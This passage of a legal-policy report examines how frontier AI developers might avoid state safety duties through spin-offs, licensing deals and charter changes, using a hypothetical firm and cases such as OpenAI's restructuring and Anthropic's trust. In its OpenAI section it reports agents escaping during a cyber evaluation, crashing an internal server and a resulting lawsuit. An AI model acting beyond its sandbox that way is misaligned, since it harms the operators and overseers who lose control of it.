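Some companies do shed their liabilities. Four of the largest American coal companies used bankruptcy to escape $5.2 billion in environmental and pension obligations between 2012 and 2017, according to research cited by Larcker and colleagues. The best-known spin-off cases are those that ended in court, so they probably make the strategy look riskier than it is.

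### Johnson & Johnson's talc claims

In 2021, Johnson & Johnson tried to settle lawsuits over its talcum powder in bankruptcy court while keeping the rest of the group out of bankruptcy. Since about 2013, thousands of people had sued it, alleging that asbestos in the powder had given them cancer. In what lawyers call the "Texas two-step", it used a Texas law that lets a company divide itself and choose which part takes on which liabilities, and the new subsidiary holding the talc liabilities then filed for bankruptcy.

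Johnson & Johnson had promised its subsidiary up to $61.5 billion to pay the claims. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a company with that much support was not in financial distress and could not use bankruptcy, as Bloomberg Law's *J&J Bankruptcy Ruling Knocks Money Deal in ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2023) reports. Hours after the court dismissed its case, the subsidiary accepted a smaller promise of about $30 billion and filed again. The subsidiary's chief legal officer acknowledged that the change was meant to meet the court's objection. The bankruptcy court dismissed the second case too.

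A third subsidiary, Red River Talc, proposed a $9 billion fund for more than 90,000 claims. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains why Judge Lopez rejected the plan on March 31, 2025. The claimants' vote had serious irregularities, including thousands of votes that changed from "no" to "yes". The plan would also have released hundreds of other companies and people, most of them not bankrupt, from claims without the consent of every claimant. The Supreme Court had ruled out such releases in 2024, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. After Judge Lopez's decision, Johnson & Johnson said it would return to defending the lawsuits in the ordinary courts.

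If the parent funds the subsidiary generously, the subsidiary may be too healthy for bankruptcy, but if it doesn't, creditors can argue, as they did over Tronox, that the parent moved the money out of their reach. The judges in the talc cases, however, ruled on who may use bankruptcy and did not prevent the company from dividing itself. A developer that wanted only to fall below a regulatory threshold would not need to use bankruptcy.

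### Licensing deals in place of mergers

AI companies have developed their own way of moving a business without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, including two of its founders, and paid for a licence to its models. That September, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could still review the deal as a merger, because the staff and the licence together gave Microsoft part of Inflection's business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor.

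In December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, a maker of chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder and other senior staff. Groq continued as a separate company. American law requires companies to notify the government before large acquisitions of shares or assets, but hiring people is not an acquisition, and a non-exclusive licence generally isn't one either. In January 2026 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

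The same kind of deal could separate a model from the company that owes safety duties for it. If a large software company hired Larkfield's researchers and licensed its model, Larkfield would keep its duties but might have nobody left who understood the model. The software company would have the staff and a copy of the model, but it would not be a frontier developer until it began its own frontier training run.

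The British authority avoided this problem in competition law by looking at what Microsoft had obtained rather than whether it had bought shares. A safety law could likewise place duties on any company that takes over a frontier developer's staff and can use its model.

### Larkfield keeps its research in a subsidiary

New York's RAISE Act is a good test of whether splitting a company avoids safety obligations, because it has a revenue threshold, a territorial clause and a broad definition of "person". Larkfield could not get below the threshold by training its next model in a subsidiary, because the parent's revenue would still count.

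Larkfield might still limit what it would have to pay if the model caused harm. Victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims, but usually only against the subsidiary, whose assets would limit what they could collect. The RAISE Act also lets a large frontier developer argue that another person was responsible for the harm, and each company in a divided group could blame the others.

To get this protection, Larkfield would have to let the subsidiary run its own training and safety work. If Larkfield's researchers directed the training run, the state could argue that Larkfield had trained the model itself. *Bestfoods* concerned a different statute, but its distinction between supervising a subsidiary and running its facility would apply naturally to a data centre.

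### Larkfield spins off half the business

A spin-off could take the research company below the threshold if nobody controls both companies. But a normal spin-off would give Larkfield's 27% investor 27% of each company. If that stake amounts to control, the two companies remain affiliates and the split doesn't take the research company below the threshold. This example therefore assumes that the investor sells its shares in the research company to many small buyers.

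Larkfield also has to decide which half of its business to move into the new company. If it moves the researchers and leaves the customers with the original corporation, that corporation is still a large frontier developer because of the models it has already trained. To free the company that sells to customers from that status, Larkfield would have to move the profitable business into a new company, as Kerr-McGee did.

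Suppose the split happens on July 1, 2027, and the research company then licenses its models to the seller for $400 million a year. The results depend on which of the two companies is new.

| | Research moves to a new company | Customers move to a new company |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | Still a large frontier developer, because it trained the existing model | Not a frontier developer, because it has trained nothing |
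| The research company, with fees of $400 million a year | Not large, unless its former affiliates' revenue counts | Large until the end of 2028 |
| The research company, with fees of $600 million a year | Large from January 2029, or earlier if its former affiliates' revenue counts | Large throughout |

The dates follow from the rule that only the preceding calendar year's revenue counts. If the research company is the original corporation, it earned $2 billion in 2026. In 2027 it earns about $1 billion from customers before the split and $200 million in licence fees afterwards, so it remains large throughout 2028. It stops being large in January 2029, after earning $400 million in 2028.

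A new research company starts with no revenue of its own. With fees of $600 million a year, it would earn only $300 million in the second half of 2027, and the act has no rule for scaling part-year revenue up to a full year. It could therefore train and license a frontier model for eighteen months before the fuller duties applied. New York could shorten the gap by adding such a rule and by counting what the business earned before the split.

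Putting research in a new company would also help Larkfield with its next model. The seller's duties would cover the existing model because it trained that one, but they probably wouldn't cover the next, which it would only license. The research company would then be the only frontier developer responsible for the group's most capable model, and it would owe only the basic duties. Larkfield could even put both halves into new companies, leaving the original corporation with no business, only a record of having trained the existing model. That would look so artificial that a court would probably try hard to find a way around it.

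The licence fee is the easiest part of the arrangement to adjust. A fee of $400 million a year would put the research company below the threshold and a fee of $600 million would put it above, though its work would be the same. The seller could keep the fee low and support the research company in other ways, such as loans or share purchases, which would not normally count as revenue. It could also pay the research company's computing bills directly, which would be harder to classify because the act does not define gross revenue.

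Shareholders would eventually limit how much the research company could undercharge the other company for its models. On the day of the split, most shareholders own both companies and lose little from a low price. As the shares change hands, the research company's owners will want a proper price. A low fee agreed before the split and fixed for ten years would prevent them from getting one, and it would also be evidence that the companies were not really independent.

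### Whether the licence counts as deployment

A frontier developer must publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it. New York defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...". The act does not define "third party", so a transfer to a subsidiary might not count as deployment. After a spin-off, the company selling access to the model is clearly a third party, so licensing the model to it is deployment.

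The research company would therefore have to publish its report when it handed over the model, perhaps months before the public could use it. But if the company no longer counted as large, the report would not have to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk.

The companies could try to postpone the report by describing the handover as a test, since access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model is not deployment. That description would be accurate while the seller was only testing the model. Once the seller could offer the model to its customers, the main purpose of the access would be commercial, and the research company would have deployed the model. If a court disagreed, there might be nobody who owed the report, because the seller would be deploying the model but would not be a frontier developer.

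If the seller serves customers in New York, the act covers the model, and the research company owes the duties for it even if it stays in San Francisco.

The split could do more harm to incident reporting. The 72-hour deadline starts when the frontier developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to believe so. After the split, the seller runs the model and sees most of what goes wrong, but it has no duty to report if it has never trained a frontier model. The research company might hear about an incident weeks later without having broken the law. New York could require frontier developers to include a term in every licence that makes the licensee tell them about incidents immediately.

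### Whether the two companies act in concert

If the research company and the seller are "acting in concert", New York can treat them as one person that both trained the model and earned the $2 billion, and the fuller duties apply.

Coordination alone cannot be enough to make two companies joint developers, because all long-term suppliers and customers coordinate. A better test is whether the companies act together in training the model, since a company becomes a frontier developer through training. A seller that pays the market price for a finished model is a customer, while one that finances the training run in advance, decides what the model should be able to do and supplies its users' conversations for reinforcement learning is much closer to a joint developer.

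A regulator would find most of this evidence in contracts and emails, which it may not know to ask for. New York's disclosure rules give its regulator some warning. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model is transferred. A privately held developer must also list everyone who held 5% or more of it or its predecessors in the past five years. If Larkfield moved its model to a new company while it was still a large frontier developer, the state would learn about the transfer and could ask who would train the next model.

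Without a finding that the companies act in concert, New York would have to change the revenue test. It could count all the revenue that a developer's models earn, whichever company receives it. The research company would then qualify as large, whatever its licence fee, because customers pay $2 billion for its models.

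## Changing the charter: nonprofit control, public benefit status and mergers

Larkfield could also change its founding documents and leave its staff, models and subsidiaries as they are. Its statutory safety duties would stay the same, because none of them depends on whether a developer is a public benefit corporation.

Whoever has the power to change a charter, trust or agreement can remove a duty that exists only in that document. A reviewer has to find out who holds that power, which may be a majority shareholder, a group of trustees or a state official.

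A company also has some choice over which of its promises are legally enforceable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, commits it to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in fields such as cyberattacks. In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found that this second framework leaves out the commitment to stop. California can seek penalties if OpenAI departs from the second framework, so OpenAI can drop the stronger commitment to stop development more easily than the commitments in that framework.

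### OpenAI's plan and its retreat

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit company in which investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The nonprofit's board kept final legal authority over the business and used it in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. But the board could not make the staff accept its decision. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within a week.

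In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the for-profit business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and run charitable programmes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In May 2025, after pressure from both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

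The two officials then negotiated the terms. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because of political resistance to the plan, though the company said it had no plans to leave. Moving its headquarters would not have freed OpenAI from review, because Delaware's authority came from the nonprofit's charter and California supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state.

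On October 28, 2025, Jennings and Bonta announced they would not object to the revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

### What the agreements kept

The most detailed terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and the nonprofit signed on October 27.

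| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts only while the foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, which its own board may give up |
| Safety decisions | The corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | The agreement does not define "safety and security issues" |
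| Safety and Security Committee | It remains a committee of the foundation and can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | The foundation can change the committee's authority after giving California advance notice |
| Major transactions | The foundation must approve in writing a change of mission, a sale of material assets or, in most cases, new shares that carry votes for directors | The approval comes from the foundation, not from a public official |
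| Notice | The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state | California has no veto |
| Headquarters | The foundation and the corporation both keep their headquarters in California | Subject to the foundation's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law |

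The provision in the last row is weaker than the state's announcement suggested. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General welcomed "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". But under the agreement, either board could argue that its duties required a move, and the notice rule implies that a move is possible.

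The notice period still gives the attorney general time to ask a court to stop a transaction, and it does not begin until the foundation has supplied all the material facts. The state can hire experts to review the transaction at the foundation's expense. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes.

However, the agreement sets no penalties and has no clause that binds a successor. The foundation is the party to it, so a company that bought the business from the foundation would not be. California would have to act during the 21 days before the foundation agreed to the sale.

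Delaware's conditions are similar but do not include the promise to stay in California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

Critics disagreed on whether any of this would matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still described the outcome as contrary to the charitable mission, but as a substantial improvement on the original plan.

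### Why charity law gave the officials leverage

A nonprofit has no shareholders who can object if its directors give away its assets, so the law assigns that role to the state attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In California, the attorney general supervises charitable assets and can enforce a nonprofit's articles of incorporation.

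The officials could therefore question the transaction before it happened, without having to show that OpenAI's models were dangerous or that the company had broken a safety rule. They could ask whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price and whether its mission would survive. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to help assess the price. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring for a long time while OpenAI was trying to raise capital. That risk gave the company a reason to accept safety terms that no charity statute specifically required.

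No AI statute gave them a comparable position. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it does not require a developer to seek approval before changing its owners or charter. New York's law will require a large developer to update its disclosure statement when it transfers a frontier model, but the state cannot refuse the transfer.

This leverage existed because OpenAI had belonged to a charity. Anthropic and xAI never did, so they had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. The leverage was also greatest before the deal closed. Since then, the two attorneys general have had only their ordinary powers over the foundation and whatever they can enforce under the agreements.

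### What 2026 added

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had missed the three-year filing deadline, and the judge dismissed the claims, including one for breach of charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that Musk would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so it sets no precedent for or against the next developer that tries to leave nonprofit control.

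The trial produced the best evidence that the safety committee has an effect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. That is a partial answer to Weissman, although the public does not know which models were delayed or how long the delays lasted.

The escape of OpenAI's models in July was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The agreements require safety decisions like these to be based on the mission alone, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about them. The committee consists of part-time directors,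 and the coalition found no public evidence that it has its own staff.

The coalition checked 20 commitments and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It had concerns about several of the rest, and two were not yet due. The agreement entitles the attorney general to a copy of the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, but OpenAI has not published that contract, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

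One of the two outstanding deadlines has since been met. On September 9, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. The overlap matters for any future restructuring because those nine would vote on whether the foundation should give up control of a company they also direct.

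CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California sued the foundation and the corporation on November 16 over the hack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public information. OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to meet regularly with the attorney general's office and keep it informed, but the state says it did not get the facts it wanted that way.

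The state sued under unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of every form, so OpenAI could not have avoided this lawsuit by amending its charter. If the state wins its claim about misleading statements, voluntary safety policies will also carry more legal risk than they appear to, at least while a company tells the public that it follows them.

OpenAI may soon change its ownership again. It confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Selling shares to the public would not necessarily weaken the foundation's control, which depends on its Class N shares rather than its 26% stake. But a listing that gave other shareholders new rights to vote for directors would normally need the foundation's written approval, and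 one that reduced the rights of Class N shares would require notice to California.

### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose, and who can end it

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A person injured by an unsafe model may have other claims but cannot sue to enforce the public benefit, and the statute gives the attorney general no special role.

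A shareholder who does sue will find it hard to win, because directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware does not require it to publish the report.

Ending public benefit status is fairly easy. In Delaware, the board must first propose the change, and then a majority of the voting shares can approve it, unless the company's charter requires more. The same majority can approve a merger into an ordinary corporation, which also ends the public benefit purpose. Delaware required a two-thirds vote until 2020, and Nevada still does.

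A company can also change its stated purpose while keeping its public benefit status. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's charters and found that its stated benefit in 2021 was to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic could make this change without any public official's approval, though nothing suggests that it meant to weaken its purpose.

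### xAI and the merger with SpaceX

Benefit corporation status can be easy to drop. Musk's own AI company, xAI, was a Nevada benefit corporation for about a year, from 2023 to 2024, and then became an ordinary corporation, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). Nevada's two-thirds rule protects a public purpose only if holders of more than a third of the votes want to keep it, which is unlikely when the founder has concentrated control.

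By May 2026 xAI had merged with SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. xAI had already given up its status as a benefit corporation. Otherwise, its shareholders would have had to decide whether the merger should end its public purpose.

The merger with SpaceX could only add to xAI's statutory duties, because SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the $500 million threshold.

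### Anthropic's trust and its listing

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. It added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because that status alone gives outsiders little power. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The number of directors they elect was to rise gradually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

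Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before its November listing, divides power among several classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board, but has no vote on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
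| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

Public investors therefore cannot choose most of the directors or outvote the founders. They could not make Anthropic drop its public benefit status without the founders' support.

The founders are in a stronger position because, under Delaware's default rule, their 50.1% would be enough to approve ending public benefit status, unless the charter requires a larger majority or a separate vote by another class. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the board. The trust's protection therefore depends on keeping its control of those seats.

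The trust's control has not always been secure. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors in October 2026, shortly before the listing, but had left one of those seats empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie, so the trust could not be sure of winning a vote.

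The rules for removing the trust's power are less clear. The charter in force that October let the Class T share become an ordinary share only with the consent of the trust and a large majority of several other classes. But the trust also has its own founding agreement, which was not public then. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders restructure or dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026) read the listing documents and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

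If that is right, the trust protects Anthropic's purpose much better against outside investors than against the people who run the company. The arrangement may suit a company whose founders care more about safety than its investors do, but it offers little protection if the founders change their minds. OpenAI's foundation has a similar weakness, since most of its directors also direct the business, but it must at least notify a state official before giving up control.

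Anthropic's charter has also given the trust some warning of restructurings. The October version required notice before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Under an older version, described in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, the trust had five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. Five days is enough for trustees who already know about a deal to instruct a lawyer, but very little time to work out what a complicated deal would do.

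### Whether the label has any force

When OpenAI first considered becoming a public benefit corporation, McDonnell and Rozenshtein called the status a "fig leaf". They argue that a company can use its public purpose as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that neither directors' duties nor disclosure will do much to stop it. They have more confidence in arrangements that determine who chooses the board, because those give actual power to someone other than investors.

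Defenders value public benefit status because it lets directors weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls this "legal latitude." If a shareholder complains that the board delayed a profitable model over a safety concern, the board can point to the charter.

The two views are compatible, because public benefit status protects a board that chooses safety without requiring that choice. The protection adds little in everyday decisions, since American courts seldom second-guess directors' business judgment even in ordinary corporations. It matters more when a company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control must usually seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation could reject the highest bid because the bidder planned to close the safety team, though they would be almost as free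 to accept it.

OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute by barring directors from considering shareholders' returns when they decide a safety issue. A drafter who wants a public purpose to bind a board should copy that rule and give someone outside the company the right to enforce it.

### What Larkfield could drop

Suppose Larkfield became a public benefit corporation with the safe development of AI as its charter purpose. Its board passed a resolution creating a safety committee that can stop a release, and the company published a voluntary policy promising outside tests of every model. A new chief executive now wants to remove the charter purpose, the committee and the testing policy.

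| Obligation | Who could end it |
|---|---|
| Public benefit status and the safety purpose | The board and a majority of the voting shares |
| The safety committee's power to stop a release | The board alone |
| The voluntary promise of outside tests | Management, as long as it stops telling the public that the promise still holds |
| State and EU duties that depend on training, revenue or sales | Nobody at Larkfield |
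| Laws against unfair competition and public nuisance | Nobody at Larkfield |

The investor with 27% of the shares could sue over the safety purpose while it remained in the charter, but could not stop the other shareholders from removing it. Even if Larkfield's charter required a two-thirds vote, the investor would need allies with a little over 6% to block the change. An employee with half a percent could not block the change or sue alone.

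Larkfield would not need any official's consent, because it has never held charitable assets and has no agreement with an attorney general. It would need consent only if it had signed an agreement like OpenAI's, which OpenAI cannot end without California's consent. Even then, many of the changes the agreement covers would require only notice.

A founder who wanted Larkfield's safety purpose to outlast a change of management could write the committee into the charter, require a large majority to amend it, and give an independent body a class of shares with its own veto. These measures make the purpose harder to remove, but the documents must also set out what happens in a merger. Otherwise a buyer could try to use a merger to get around the limits on amending the charter.

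Larkfield's statutory safety framework would be the hardest document to discard. The company could weaken it, but the law would still require the company to have a framework and follow it, regardless of how shareholders voted.

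## Whether avoidance would pay, and what exit threats are worth

A spin-off could free Larkfield's research company from the fuller state duties, but Larkfield has no reason to arrange one unless it saves more than it costs. Avoidance pays when:

*L × (C + P) > M*

*C* is the yearly cost of complying with the duties the move would end. *P* is the penalties the company expects to pay in an average year if it stays. *L* is the number of years the escape lasts, which is lower if legislators are likely to rewrite the rule. *M* is the cost of the move, including fees, tax, delays to new models and lost customers.

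A company that cares only about money could also stay and break the law. If the fine is smaller than the cost of complying, avoidance can save the company at most the amount of the fine.

### What the penalties amount to

In California, a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. A committee analysis for the California Legislature lists the reduction among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

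New York's penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The text published by the New York State Senate adds $1,000 for each day a developer goes without a current disclosure statement, or $365,000 for a full year. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that failed to publish four documents might owe one penalty or four.

The EU can fine a company far more. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

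California's vetoed bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a developer's first violation and up to 30% for later ones. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or put public safety in imminent danger.

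| Law | Maximum penalty | Maximum for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The same |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | $30 million, then $90 million, if the compute cost $300 million |

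If Larkfield has $400 million in European sales and keeps more than 15% of that as profit, leaving Europe would cost it more than paying the EU's maximum fine of $60 million every year.

A fixed penalty also matters less as a company grows. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026). At that revenue, the EU's maximum penalty would be almost $2 billion, while California's would still be $1 million per violation.

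### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are rough, but most are tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that a strict draft of the EU's rules would add 0.07% to the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations, or about €1.4 million on almost €2 billion. That would pay for five additional staff for a little over five months, outside evaluations, documentation and quality management. The organisation wanted stricter rules and left out testing that developers already did, so the true cost may be higher, but it would have to be about fourteen times as high to reach 1% of the investment.

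Estimates from a critic of New York's bill imply a similar cost. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how many hours a developer would need to comply with a stricter version of the RAISE Act. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $395 an hour, a market rate that Rinehart quotes elsewhere for software engineers, the first year would cost at most $1.1 million. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, but Rinehart, as an opponent of the bill, had no reason to prefer low ones.

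Official estimates of compliance costs may be too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives the example of a proposed federal rule requiring quarterly reports on advanced models. The Commerce Department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. Trade groups called this a serious underestimate, and the head of a payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also cites a government review of paperwork estimates that found large errors in both directions.

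*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate: complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. It also cites compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some types of system. €400,000 is 17% of only about €2.4 million, so a percentage like this probably applies to small systems rather than frontier models.

### Larkfield's sum under two rules

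Suppose Larkfield is considering the spin-off that would take its research company below the $500 million revenue threshold. Apart from the penalty limits, every figure here is an assumption:

- **Cost of the move:** $150 million. This consists of $60 million for advisers and duplicate management, $50 million because the work delays the next model by a month, and $40 million in profit from customers who leave. The spin-off is tax-free.
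- **Compliance:** $5 million a year, about three times the Future Society's estimate. The spin-off ends all of this cost, which is generous, because the company that trained the existing model would still owe some duties.
- **Penalties:** a 20% chance each year of paying $3 million in New York and $1 million in California, or $0.8 million on average.
- **Duration:** three years before legislators close the gap.

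Now suppose both states also made large frontier developers wait six months before releasing a new model. Larkfield releases one model a year, and each month of delay costs it $50 million in profit that it never recovers, because newer models soon replace the delayed one. The rule would therefore cost Larkfield $300 million a year.

| | Today's disclosure rules | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
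| Yearly cost of complying | $5 million | $305 million |
| Expected yearly penalties | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Saving over three years | $17.4 million | $917.4 million |
| Cost of the spin-off | $150 million | $150 million |
| Result of avoidance | Loses $132.6 million | Gains $767.4 million |

Under today's rules, a developer would have to escape its obligations for almost 26 years to recover the cost of restructuring. With the six-month delay, it would recover the cost with its first model. On these assumptions, avoidance starts to pay once the compulsory delay reaches about four weeks.

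The chance that legislators will close the gap matters more if Larkfield expects to escape the delay only once. It would then save about $306 million if the gap stayed open until its next release, and nothing otherwise. The spin-off would still be worth attempting if the chance of legislators closing the gap before that release was below about 50%.

The $50 million a month is the least certain figure. If every competitor also had to wait, Larkfield would lose fewer customers. But a developer that escaped while the others waited would gain a six-month lead, so the first to restructure might earn more than estimated here.

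The example also assumes that Larkfield would obey the delay rule if it stayed. If the only sanction were a $3 million fine, it could save $300 million by releasing the model on schedule and paying the fine. Even SB 1047's 30% penalty would cost it only $90 million. Courts therefore need the power to keep the model off the market, which SB 1047 would have given them. Once they have that power, avoiding the rule becomes valuable, so its drafters also need to close the gap that the spin-off uses.

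### How governments respond

How long an escape lasts depends on the government's response. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game with three main steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. Companies comply or exploit differences between jurisdictions to evade the rules.
3. The government tolerates this or extends its reach, for example by covering foreign conduct that affects its residents.

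If the government extends its reach, a company can still withdraw from the market, as Google did in China.

A company choosing at the second step has to predict the third. If Larkfield were sure that New York would close the gap before the company's next release, it would not pay for the spin-off, even under the delay rule. A government with a reputation for acting quickly can therefore deter avoidance without acting each time. Lancieri and colleagues similarly expect more compliance when companies fear that tougher rules will follow.

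Extending a law has drawbacks for the government too. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between arbitrage, in which companies take advantage of the weakest rules, and fragmentation, in which countries' rules diverge. Fragmentation may force developers to build separate models for separate markets, which raises their costs, and some may leave a market. A government that fears losing access to the best models may tolerate some avoidance.

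The game does not put numbers on these choices, so it cannot predict which side will give way. It also treats government as a single player, but California's legislature would have to pass another bill while developers lobbied against it. Developers can also influence the first step by warning legislators that a proposed law will drive them out.

### Exit threats against AI bills

SB 1047 attracted several such warnings. In an August letter, OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The letter also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state. OpenAI did not say that it would itself leave.

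A reporter interviewed for Marketplace's *The AI safety bill dividing Silicon Valley* (2024) said some companies claimed they would have to leave to avoid the bill. The trade group Chamber of Progress predicted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the threat of perjury charges would make developers flee. That threat was in an earlier version of the bill, and the final version replaced it with a signed statement of compliance.

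Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would cover any company that served Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. However, the bill had no territorial clause to settle this. In a press release reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Wiener also said the industry had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and been wrong.

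The industry was also divided. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic eventually did too. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether the threats were real.

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Trade groups had opposed it or asked for amendments, while Anthropic supported it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

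No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. OpenAI published a framework to comply with the law and later asked the state to strengthen it. In 2025, the company reportedly discussed leaving over the review of its nonprofit structure, not over an AI safety law, and it ultimately promised to stay.

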